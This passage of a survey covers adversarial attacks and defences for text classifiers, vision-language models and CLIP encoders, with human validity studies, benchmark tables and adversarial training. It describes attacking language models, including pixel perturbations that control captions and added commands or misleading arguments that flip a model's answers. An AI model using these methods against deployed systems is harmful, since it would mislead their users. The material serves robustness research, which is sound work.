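Whether an edit preserves the correct label also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a kid with a red hat is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely change the label of a film review. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that even a true synonym can change the label. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes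 the correct answer.

Many attacks use similarity scores as a substitute for a real limit on the change, but a high score doesn't guarantee the same meaning. BAE's texts scored higher on sentence similarity when it both replaced and inserted words than when it only replaced them, but Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators recognised the original sentiment less often in the texts with insertions. Insertion keeps more of the original words, which probably raises the score even when the new words alter the meaning.

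### Distractor sentences

A long edit can leave the correct answer unchanged. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked question-answering models by adding a sentence to the passage that resembled the question but was about something else.

Suppose a passage says that the bridge in Alden opened in 1932, and a question asks when it opened. The attacker adds "The tunnel in Marlow opened in 1957." The answer is still 1932, but a model that picks a date near the word "opened" may answer 1957. This edit adds seven words, so by word count it is much larger than changing "good" to "bad". The edit is also easier to check, because a person only has to confirm that the new sentence doesn't answer the question.

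Jia and Liang tested 16 published models. The average F1 score, which measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. All the models predate BERT, so these figures don't show how well Transformers resist distractors.

### Embedding changes that match no text

Some researchers avoid the problem of discrete words by perturbing a text's embeddings directly and limiting the size of the shift, as they would for pixels. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, because a slightly shifted vector almost never equals a row of the embedding table.

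Image embeddings are much less restricted than text embeddings. In ViT-Base with 16-pixel image patches, an embedding has as many numbers as its patch has pixel values. If the projection matrix E is invertible, every change to the embedding corresponds to exactly one change to the pixels. That pixel change may be large in some directions or push values outside the valid range, and saving the image rounds it to whole grey levels.

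Xu and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker turns perturbed embeddings back into the nearest words. They attacked a recurrent network with an attention layer, which was 96.8% accurate on short Yelp reviews. A gradient method of this kind reduced accuracy to 72.7%, but its successful texts scored only 2.7 against the originals on BLEU, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100. Xu and colleagues describe this output as word salad. TextFooler reduced accuracy about as far, to 73.6%, with a BLEU score of 88.5.

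An error on a perturbed embedding shows that the model is sensitive to small changes in a text's embedding, but not that any real text causes the error. Someone who runs the model can feed it perturbed embeddings, but an ordinary user can't. Resistance to small shifts in an embedding also doesn't prove that a model resists word swaps, because the nearest real word may be much further away. Perturbing embeddings can still be useful in training, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from training on altered texts.

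### What the attack papers reported

The papers that introduced TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE all included human evaluations, with mostly favourable results. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 film-review sentences and 100 SNLI pairs before and after the attack. The labels agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs.

Other papers reported how often judges chose the correct label. The table includes *LimeAttack* (2023), which introduced an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels.

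| Attack and texts | Judges | Correct on originals | Correct on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 3 | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | 3 | 90% | 70% |
| BAE replacing words, three sentiment datasets | 3 | 90–96% | 84–85% |
| LimeAttack, film reviews | 2 per text | 81.2% | 76.7% |

The 20-point loss on MNLI is a concern because the attack evidently changed or obscured the correct answer for many pairs. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in words that the two sentences share. They also concede that BERT's suggested words are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant.

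Several of these papers asked readers whether the original and altered texts were similar. Morris and colleagues objected that readers may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an earlier genetic algorithm 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

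### The case that BERT is robust

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argued in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that nearly all successful synonym attacks are invalid. Two of them, Meng and Wattenhofer, had published an attack of their own the year before in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020). In that paper's human evaluation, the attack mostly preserved content and sentiment.

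The new study ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG's News and Yelp, with 1,000 texts from each. The attacks were the three above and PWWS, which takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. For each attack, crowdworkers judged 100 pairs of words without context and 100 short text fragments with the changed word highlighted. Ten workers rated each word pair. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree that the change preserves the meaning) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings below are for fragments.

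| Attack | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the lowest rating although it required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, the strictest such threshold of the four.

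These ratings are for single replacements, but most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every replacement in it was valid, meaning that it had an average rating of at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). They estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of valid replacements. With TextFooler's q of about 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance is 5.8% with two changes and 1.4% with three. Over all attack lengths, the estimate was around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Between 96% and 99% of successful attacks therefore failed to preserve meaning by this standard.

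The formula treats replacements in the same text as independent. If good replacements tend to occur together, more texts will contain only good ones, and in the extreme case up to 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but consider their estimate of valid attacks generous, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone.

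Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with a minimum word similarity of 0.5, while Jin and colleagues describe 0.7, so the raters may have seen looser synonyms. The attack also compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, which let the meaning drift a little at every step. When Hauser and colleagues changed the attack to compare each version with the original, its success rate fell to 25.0% on AG's News and 49.2% on Yelp.

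### Reversing attacks with random synonyms

Hauser and colleagues also tested a defence with two parts. During training, it replaces important words with random neighbours from a table of word vectors and adds the altered texts to each batch. When the model is in use, a post-processing step works as follows:

1. Make eight copies of the input text.
2. In each copy, replace 40% of the words, apart from stop words, with random near-synonyms.
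3. Add up the model's logits over the eight copies and choose the class with the highest total.

The training step reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Post-processing reduced it further, to 3.9% and 4.4%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on each dataset. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5%, but this test added a minimum word similarity for their substitutions, which alone had cut PWWS's success rate on AG's News from 65.0% to 16.4%.

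The attacks queried only the model, and the defence then post-processed the texts that fooled it. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would face the whole system, and leave that test for future work. The results show that many adversarial texts stop working after further random changes, but an attacker might still find texts that survive them.

The two halves of the paper are also in tension. The defence counts as successful when it restores the original label, but that is right only if the label still fits the altered text, and it doesn't if the attack has changed "good" to "bad".

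### Meaning can change while the label survives

BAE's change from "many delights" to "enough delights" weakened the praise but left the review positive. The classifier's task was to predict that label, so its negative prediction was a real error, even though Hauser and colleagues might count the attack as invalid.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested on a larger scale whether people still choose the correct label for attacked texts. Three of the attack papers they surveyed had no human evaluation, and most of the others used six judges or fewer. Their study had 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants chose the correct label for 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the attacked ones.

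Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was not significantly different from the accuracy on the original texts. Accuracy was 71.1% on BERT-Attack's texts and 55.4%, close to chance, on BAE's.

Participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the figures need correcting. The correction here assumes that people are as accurate on attacked texts that keep their label as on originals. If they guess at random on the rest, about 93% of TextFooler's texts and 14% of BAE's kept their label. If the rest clearly have the opposite sentiment, the estimates are 96% and 57%. These estimates are rough, and the study used only texts of up to 50 words, chosen to cover a wide range of perturbation sizes. But the estimates suggest that most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment are real model errors, while many of BAE's may not be.

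The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the correct label. Limiting that number can make an attack less noticeable, but this result gives no reason to think that it also helps people choose the correct label.

*TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, also distinguishes keeping a text's label from keeping its meaning, and describes keeping the label as the narrower requirement. In one review, an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", so the new label was correct. Five workers labeled each of 5,581 attacked texts in the collection.

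The gap is probably smaller in fact-checking, where changing a detail can change whether a claim is true. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which 7% of the attack's texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted a model with adversarial training, which may have forced the attack to make larger changes.

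### Valid errors under stricter rules

An invalid adversarial example doesn't show that the model made an error, so published success rates overstate how often models fail. To test how many attacks still succeed under stricter rules, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for preserving meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on three review datasets. Across five datasets, the success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

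One of the remaining errors is hard to dispute. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" changed the classification to positive.

Valid attacks could succeed more often than 5–15% of the time. Hauser and colleagues found that the strict thresholds also exclude replacements that people accept, and the tests covered only one source of synonyms. When Morris and colleagues removed just the word-similarity threshold, success rose to between 53% and 87%, though presumably with many more invalid texts. Participants in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) also wrote a substantial number of valid examples by replacing words without changing the meaning. Their texts were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but the participants needed far fewer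 attempts.

When both attacks had to follow the same strict constraints, the genetic algorithm's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's on film reviews (12.0% against 10.6%). Morris and colleagues concluded that TextFooler's higher published success rates came from looser constraints, not from a better search.

A valid example can still look suspicious. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. They knew some texts had been altered, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers.

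How much it matters whether readers notice a change depends on the threat model. A phishing email has to convince its reader as well as pass the filter. But Morris and colleagues describe people who share illegal PDFs, whose readers know that someone altered the file and don't mind as long as they can understand it.

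## Language models and vision-language models under attack

A large generative model produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. It has no classification head with a fixed list of labels, so an attacker who uses the cross-entropy has to apply it to the tokens of an answer. If the model also accepts images, the attacker can change the answer by changing pixels.

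### From one answer token to a whole answer

A user can turn a generative model into a classifier by asking a question with a few possible answers and looking only at the first token of the reply. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues tested models this way in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026). If the possible answers are "yes" and "no", only their two logits matter, so the attacker has the same aim as with a BERT classifier.

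For an answer y with several tokens, the losses of the single tokens add up. With an image x and a prompt p, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the total as

L(x, p, y) = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, p), summed over all tokens t

An untargeted attack adds a perturbation δ to the image to maximise this loss for a correct answer, while a targeted attack minimises it for a text the attacker has chosen. Attackers can also use such objectives to make chat models break their safety rules.

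A high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. Suppose the correct caption begins "A dog" and the attack makes "dog" very unlikely. The model may then write "A puppy", which is also correct. Targeted attacks must meet a stricter condition, because every token of the target must be likely given the tokens before it. If the model samples its tokens and gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole target only about 35% of the time.

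### How a changed image reaches the language model

LLaVA, an open vision-language model, joins a language model to the vision transformer from CLIP. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, a pixel change takes this path:

1. The vision transformer cuts an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 image patches and computes a vector for each. Self-attention spreads the effect of a change in one image patch to the others.
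2. A small network, the projection, converts each vector into an embedding of the size that the language model uses.
3. The language model processes these embeddings together with those of the question.
4. It generates the answer, and each new token can attend to the altered embeddings.

The attacker computes the loss on the model's answer and backpropagates it to the image pixels. PGD then works as it does on a classifier.

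Image embeddings don't have to match any row of the language model's embedding table. An attacker who can upload an image can therefore shift the language model's input almost continuously, which an attacker who can only type cannot do.

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision combines the two parts differently. It inserts cross-attention layers after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model so that the text tokens can take in information from the image. The gradient can pass back through these layers too.

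Malik and colleagues measured how much of an attack's damage occurs before the language model processes the image. In LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder, the projected vectors of an attacked image and its original had an average cosine similarity of 0.53. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised the similarity to 0.71 and greatly improved the model's captions and answers. The language model had not changed, so much of the harm must have come from the altered visual vectors. However, Malik and colleagues say that the improvement doesn't extend to an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence.

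### Success rates on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

Malik and colleagues attacked a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters on two captioning datasets and four sets of questions about images, using 500 images from each. They scored captions with CIDEr, which rewards phrases that also occur in human captions of the same image. The table shows averages over the datasets at a budget of 8/255. The first attack runs APGD for 100 steps against one correct answer. The second attacks several correct answers, then tries again at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed.

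| Image encoder | Captions: clean | First attack | Second attack | Questions: clean | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

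With the standard encoder, the second attack left no correct answers. The first attack had left 12.5% correct, so it overstated the model's robustness. Part of the reason may be that an attack on one correct answer, such as "dog", can leave another, such as "puppy", intact.

For targeted attacks, Malik and colleagues took 25 images, chose three false captions for each and ran APGD for 10,000 steps. Against LLaVA with the standard encoder, the success rate was close to 100% at both 4/255 and 8/255. Seventy-five attempts are a small sample, but the result agrees with earlier work. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* describes a 2023 study in which Schlarmann and Hein controlled the captions of OpenFlamingo, another open model, with changes of just 1/255.

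That December 2025 paper also reports much milder damage from its own untargeted PGD attacks. It tested them on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model, using 500 questions about images.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |

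These figures probably reflect the attack more than the models. Llama's accuracy was higher at 128/255 than at 8/255. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does, so accuracy could not have risen if the attack had found the worst image at each budget. The attack used only 5 to 30 steps, and the scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer or formed part of one. On the same question dataset, Malik and colleagues' first attack reduced the smaller LLaVA's accuracy from 75.5% to 26.3% at 8/255, and their second attack reduced it to zero.

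The December 2025 paper suggests that Llama 3.2 Vision may be more robust than LLaVA, because it lost fewer percentage points at large budgets. At 8/255, however, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers and LLaVA about 10%. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, which the paper attributes mainly to setup details such as prompt format. The comparison therefore can't show whether cross-attention makes a model harder to attack.

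Attackers can't compute gradients on a commercial model whose weights are secret, but they can try transfer attacks. The same paper cites a 2023 study in which altered images led to wrong descriptions 22% of the time on Google's Bard, 26% on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE Bot. Newer models have replaced these systems, so the rates are evidence that transfer is possible, but they don't show how often it would succeed in late 2026.

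### Attacking the image encoder alone

Many applications use the same few image encoders, so an attacker may be able to damage several of them with one perturbation. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, built an attack that needs the encoder's weights but no label, caption or question. It has two goals:

- In the last layer, it makes the attention weights differ from those of the clean image. It does this by minimising the sum of the products of the clean and the attacked weights, so tokens that received a lot of attention before should now receive little.
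- It moves the image's embedding away from the original embedding.

Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool draw the model's attention to a token the attacker controls. This attack has no such token and only pushes attention away from where it was.

Silva and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and 250 optimisation steps. Their attack reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0% on 1,000 ImageNet images, which CLIP classified by comparing them with the class names. The next table covers captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. The captioning model is a version of BLIP-2 that uses a CLIP encoder. Segmentation overlap compares the predicted and true outlines of objects on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth is scored by error, so higher values are worse.

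| Task and encoder | Clean | Attention only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, BLIP-2 with CLIP (CIDEr) | 129.1 | 7.9 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| Segmentation, DINOv2 (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Depth estimation, DINOv2 (error) | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that attacking attention works better when a task depends on where things are in the image, and attacking the embedding works better for classification and search. The captioning and segmentation results fit this conclusion, but the gap for depth is very small on this model. An attack designed for depth estimation did much more damage, with an error of 2.60.

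The attack hardly transferred between encoders. On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, it stopped CLIP's ViT-B/16 from ranking a correct caption first for 99.1% of images. The success rate fell to 6.4% when Silva and colleagues applied the same perturbations to a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, and to 2.4% on ALBEF, another vision-language model. One perturbation can therefore harm many tasks that share an encoder, but this is little evidence that it would harm applications that use a different one.

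An attacker can also look for a single perturbation that works on every image. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) adapts Patch-Fool to BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, to find a fixed set of pixel changes intended to put a chosen word in the caption of any picture. The attack optimises the changes on 20 photographs at once, placing them on the patches that most often receive high attention and minimising the loss of a caption such as "a picture of a balloon".

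On 50 new images, the attack succeeded for harmless target words 52% of the time when it changed three image patches, 84% when it changed five, and 94% when it changed seven, which make up 1.2% of the picture. For offensive words and slang, changing seven patches succeeded about 95% of the time. When Parekh spread the changes over individual pixels instead, the attack needed 20% to 35% of all pixels.

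Parekh describes the captions as arbitrary, but the published examples suggest a looser standard for success. One caption that apparently counted as a success for "balloon" reads "a balloon with a heart on it", so a caption may only have needed to contain the target word. The attacks required BLIP's weights, and Parekh did not test them on any other model.

### Robust encoders for CLIP

Since the damage starts in the image encoder, replacing the encoder is an obvious remedy. FARE, one of the encoders in the LLaVA experiment, starts from CLIP and trains it so that the vector of an attacked image stays close to the vector that the original CLIP gives the clean image. For each training image x, it reduces

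max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g_CLIP(x) − g(x + δ)‖²

where g_CLIP is the original encoder and g the new one. Because the clean vectors barely move, users can put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA without retraining the rest.

Malik and colleagues argue that this convenience limits robustness. They trained LLaVA from scratch with AdvXLCLIP, a family of encoders trained at very large scale on attacked images and their captions, without being required to match CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same architecture as CLIP's encoder, kept a caption score of 41.6 under the second attack, compared with 13.0 for FARE. It also scored higher than FARE on clean images.

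They attribute the advantage to the captions, since an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet labels did worse than FARE. That encoder was also smaller and had learned from much less data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions. A larger AdvXLCLIP model provides better evidence. It kept a caption score of 44.2, but only 32.9 after further adversarial training on ImageNet labels.

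Adversarial training of the language model can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images and left the standard CLIP encoder unchanged, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the second attack was still zero. With the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

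CLIP's text encoder needs separate protection. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to classify AG's News articles and attacked it with Charmer, changing one character per text. They also attacked the image encoder on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. The table shows accuracy for CLIP's ViT-L/14 model.

| Encoders with adversarial training | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | News: clean | News: one character changed |
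|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The robust text encoder comes from LEAF, a method that applies FARE's objective to text. To find a damaging edit during training, LEAF puts a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most harmful position and tries 50 random characters there. This takes about 3 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with about 118 seconds for Charmer. The two methods gave almost the same robustness on a smaller CLIP model.

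LEAF rejects edits that create new English words, because such edits can change which picture matches the caption. Training without this rule lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet to 65.5%.

CLIP's text encoder is also used to search for images and to process prompts in some image generators. In searches of captioned photographs, standard CLIP ranked the right image first for 49.1% of clean queries and 30.7% after an attacker changed two characters. The robust version fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, by choosing two-character edits that moved the prompt's embedding as far as possible. Of the five prompts they illustrate, two produced completely different pictures after the edits. They trained the text and image encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter text and image together.

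A model that resists small pixel changes can still be fooled by other kinds of misleading images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarially trained CLIP encoders on photographs of objects that carried a written label naming something else. Their accuracy was 31.6%, lower than standard CLIP's. They also scored lower than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A (34.2%), a collection of unmodified photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders, did best overall, but it differs from CLIP in its data and training objective, so the test doesn't identify what made it better.

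### Random typos and optimised edits

Studies of language models often use "robustness" to mean either accuracy when users make typos or format a prompt differently, or accuracy when an attacker searches for the most harmful edit. Zhou and colleagues study only the first kind, with perturbations that include typos on nearby keys, invisible characters and changes to the prompt's format.

Zhou and colleagues show that random changes to a prompt can shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction. If M(x) is a logit for the clean prompt x, the average of M over many randomly altered versions of x may differ from M(x). They call this difference a perturbation-induced bias and propose correcting it by subtracting a constant from the logit. This can help with typical errors, but an attacker chooses inputs that cause atypical ones.

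Suppose the correct answer's logit leads by 3 on the clean prompt, and random typos reduce that lead by an amount that is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A random typo then changes the answer only about 0.6% of the time, but an attacker who tries 500 independent typos has a 96% chance of finding one that works. A model can therefore be accurate on randomly misspelled prompts and still have almost no resistance to an attacker who searches for a typo that changes the answer.

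Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared random and optimised edits inside decoder-only models. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an edit can affect only its own position and those after it. They replaced tokens at random positions in encyclopedia texts, using either random tokens or tokens that HotFlip selected from a shortlist of 50. The table shows results with up to 30% of tokens replaced. Output difference is the share of the generated text that must be edited to turn one output into the other.

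| Model | Loss: random | Loss: HotFlip | Output difference: random | Output difference: HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.52 | 11.03 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.29 | 10.34 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.87 | 10.09 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.61 | 9.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

HotFlip did more damage than random tokens on all six models in the study, including when 5% of tokens were replaced. The loss may exaggerate this difference, because it appears to include the prediction error on the new tokens themselves, and HotFlip is designed to select tokens that are hard to predict. The difference in the generated text is smaller but free of this problem. In GPT-2, HotFlip also changed the internal vectors more than random tokens did at the same positions.

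Random changes alone affected the outputs and the internal vectors differently. Random tokens and random words altered GPT-2's output by similar amounts, but random tokens raised the loss more. Character noise and typos changed the internal vectors most. Part of this measured change is an artefact, because a typo can split one token into several, and the comparison then matches vectors that belong to different words.

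To find out which attention heads matter, Chan and colleagues restored the clean output of one head at a time while GPT-2 processed a perturbed text. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to produced the largest recovery. The correlation held after they accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights, at 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffled ones. They caution that this doesn't prove that copying causes the recovery.

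### When surface edits do little

A typed decision model is a new kind of language model that receives a document and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability, an option or a level on a scale instead of writing text. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports black-box attacks on the best-known one, TypeSafe's commercial model Jev.

Hu and colleagues attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and discarded every edit that changed the right answer. Another language model proposed most of the edits, and Jev's probabilities guided the search. They then tried the same texts on eight open models without searching again. Repeating a question unchanged gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

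| Change | Jev: decisions changed | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 2.4% | 0.0–4.9% |
| Paraphrase of one part | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2–10.4% |
| Character edits | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 53.8–90.8% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 47.5–87.1% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% | 52.8–89.7% |

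In one example, Jev had to identify what a customer wanted to know when they asked how many virtual cards they could create per day. Jev chose "limit" with full confidence, and misspellings, synonyms and reordered options made no difference. After the attacker added an argument that the answer had to be the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

The synonym attack's low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that Jev is much more robust than BERT, because TextFooler had a similar success rate against BERT under the strict rules of Morris and colleagues. The character attack also had tighter limits than Charmer. It could not change digits or words from the question, and it had 1,024 queries in total, fewer than Charmer uses for a single edit.

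Search still made a large difference. On a sample of 465 attacks, the first proposed edit changed 13.1% of decisions, and the full search changed 43.2%. For changes in wording and spelling, the first proposed edit worked only 0.8% of the time. Successful character attacks needed a median of 578 queries, compared with 24 for successful arguments and commands.

An added argument, like Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, should not change a careful reader's answer. The evidence is weakest on this point because language models did most of the checking. They rejected 57% of the texts with added background that was meant to be irrelevant, often because it turned out to matter. For another attack, which adds almost-correct options, the check cut the success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%. Hu and colleagues applied stricter criteria to every edit that had fooled a model, which should remove many invalid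 successes. But most of the reference answers were Jev's own consistent answers, which other language models had checked, so some errors may remain.

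## Defences and how their strength is measured

Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains a model on perturbed inputs and generates new ones as the model changes. Other defences limit how much a model's internal values change with its input, or prove that no change to the input within a set limit can alter a prediction. Measured robustness depends on the attack as well as the defence, because one attack can fail on a model that another would easily fool.

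### Adversarial training on images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation in the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, describe how training alternates between the two. For a batch of images, one step goes as follows:

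1. Add random noise within the budget to each image.
2. Keep the weights fixed and take a few PGD steps that raise the loss.
3. Run the model on the perturbed images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the correct labels.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss, and discard the perturbed images.

The defender then computes new perturbations for the next batch, using the updated weights. If the defender made all the perturbations in advance, the model could learn to handle those and stay vulnerable to others.

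Adversarial training with k attack steps needs k + 1 forward and backward passes per update instead of one. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were adversarially trained with three-step PGD at ε = 4/255, so each update took about four times as much computation as in standard training. Three steps rarely find the worst perturbation, so the training loss understates the worst-case loss. The paper therefore tested the models with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack.

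Some variants of adversarial training also use the clean images. TRADES, for example, adds a loss term for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities on the clean and perturbed images, which is zero when they match. Giving this term more weight usually makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean images.

### Adversarial training on text

A search attack such as TextFooler sends hundreds of queries per text, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Most text methods perturb the embeddings instead. The best known is FreeLB, from 2019:

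1. Look up the embeddings of a text and add a small random shift δ.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once. This gives the gradient for δ and the gradient for the weights. Store the second.
3. Move δ along its gradient, and shorten it if it exceeds the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the weights with the average of the stored gradients.

PGD training throws away the weight gradients from its attack steps. FreeLB uses them, so every pass contributes to the update.

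FreeLB moderately improves robustness to real word swaps, which may move an embedding much further than the training budget allows. Bouri and colleagues list 29.0% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler for a BERT classifier trained with FreeLB, compared with 10.3% without a defence. FreeLB++, which uses larger perturbations and more steps, reaches 45.3%. Both methods raise clean accuracy by about one point, whereas Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S lost about ten points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. One pass through the IMDB training set took 4.5 minutes with ordinary training, 20.4 with FreeLB and 49.5 with FreeLB++.

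### What vision transformers need

Vision transformers are sensitive to the training recipe. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with their ResNet's recipe, its robust accuracy fell by eight points. Recipes for ViTs often start from a model that already classifies ordinary images well, and many use a warm-up, raising ε or the learning rate gradually over the first epochs. Augmentation can also help, and it was part of the recipe that made Liu and colleagues' Swin-S more robust. However, strong augmentation can make adversarial training unstable.

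Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, offer a theoretical reason why large perturbations might hamper a ViT. Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. They analysed a model with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. In their artificial data, one image patch carries a signal vector μ that depends on the class, and the other patches contain only noise. The attacker can move each patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ.

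The outcome depends on how τ compares with the signal's length, ‖μ‖. If τ is much smaller, training goes almost as it would on clean images, and the attention layer learns to select the signal. If τ is closer to ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise. The attention weights stay nearly uniform, and the ViT turns into a linear model. This model can still generalise, but it needs more data or a stronger signal, and it trains more slowly. With even larger perturbations, the test error becomes substantial.

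In the first two cases, the theorem bounds the error under attack:

robust test error ≤ exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

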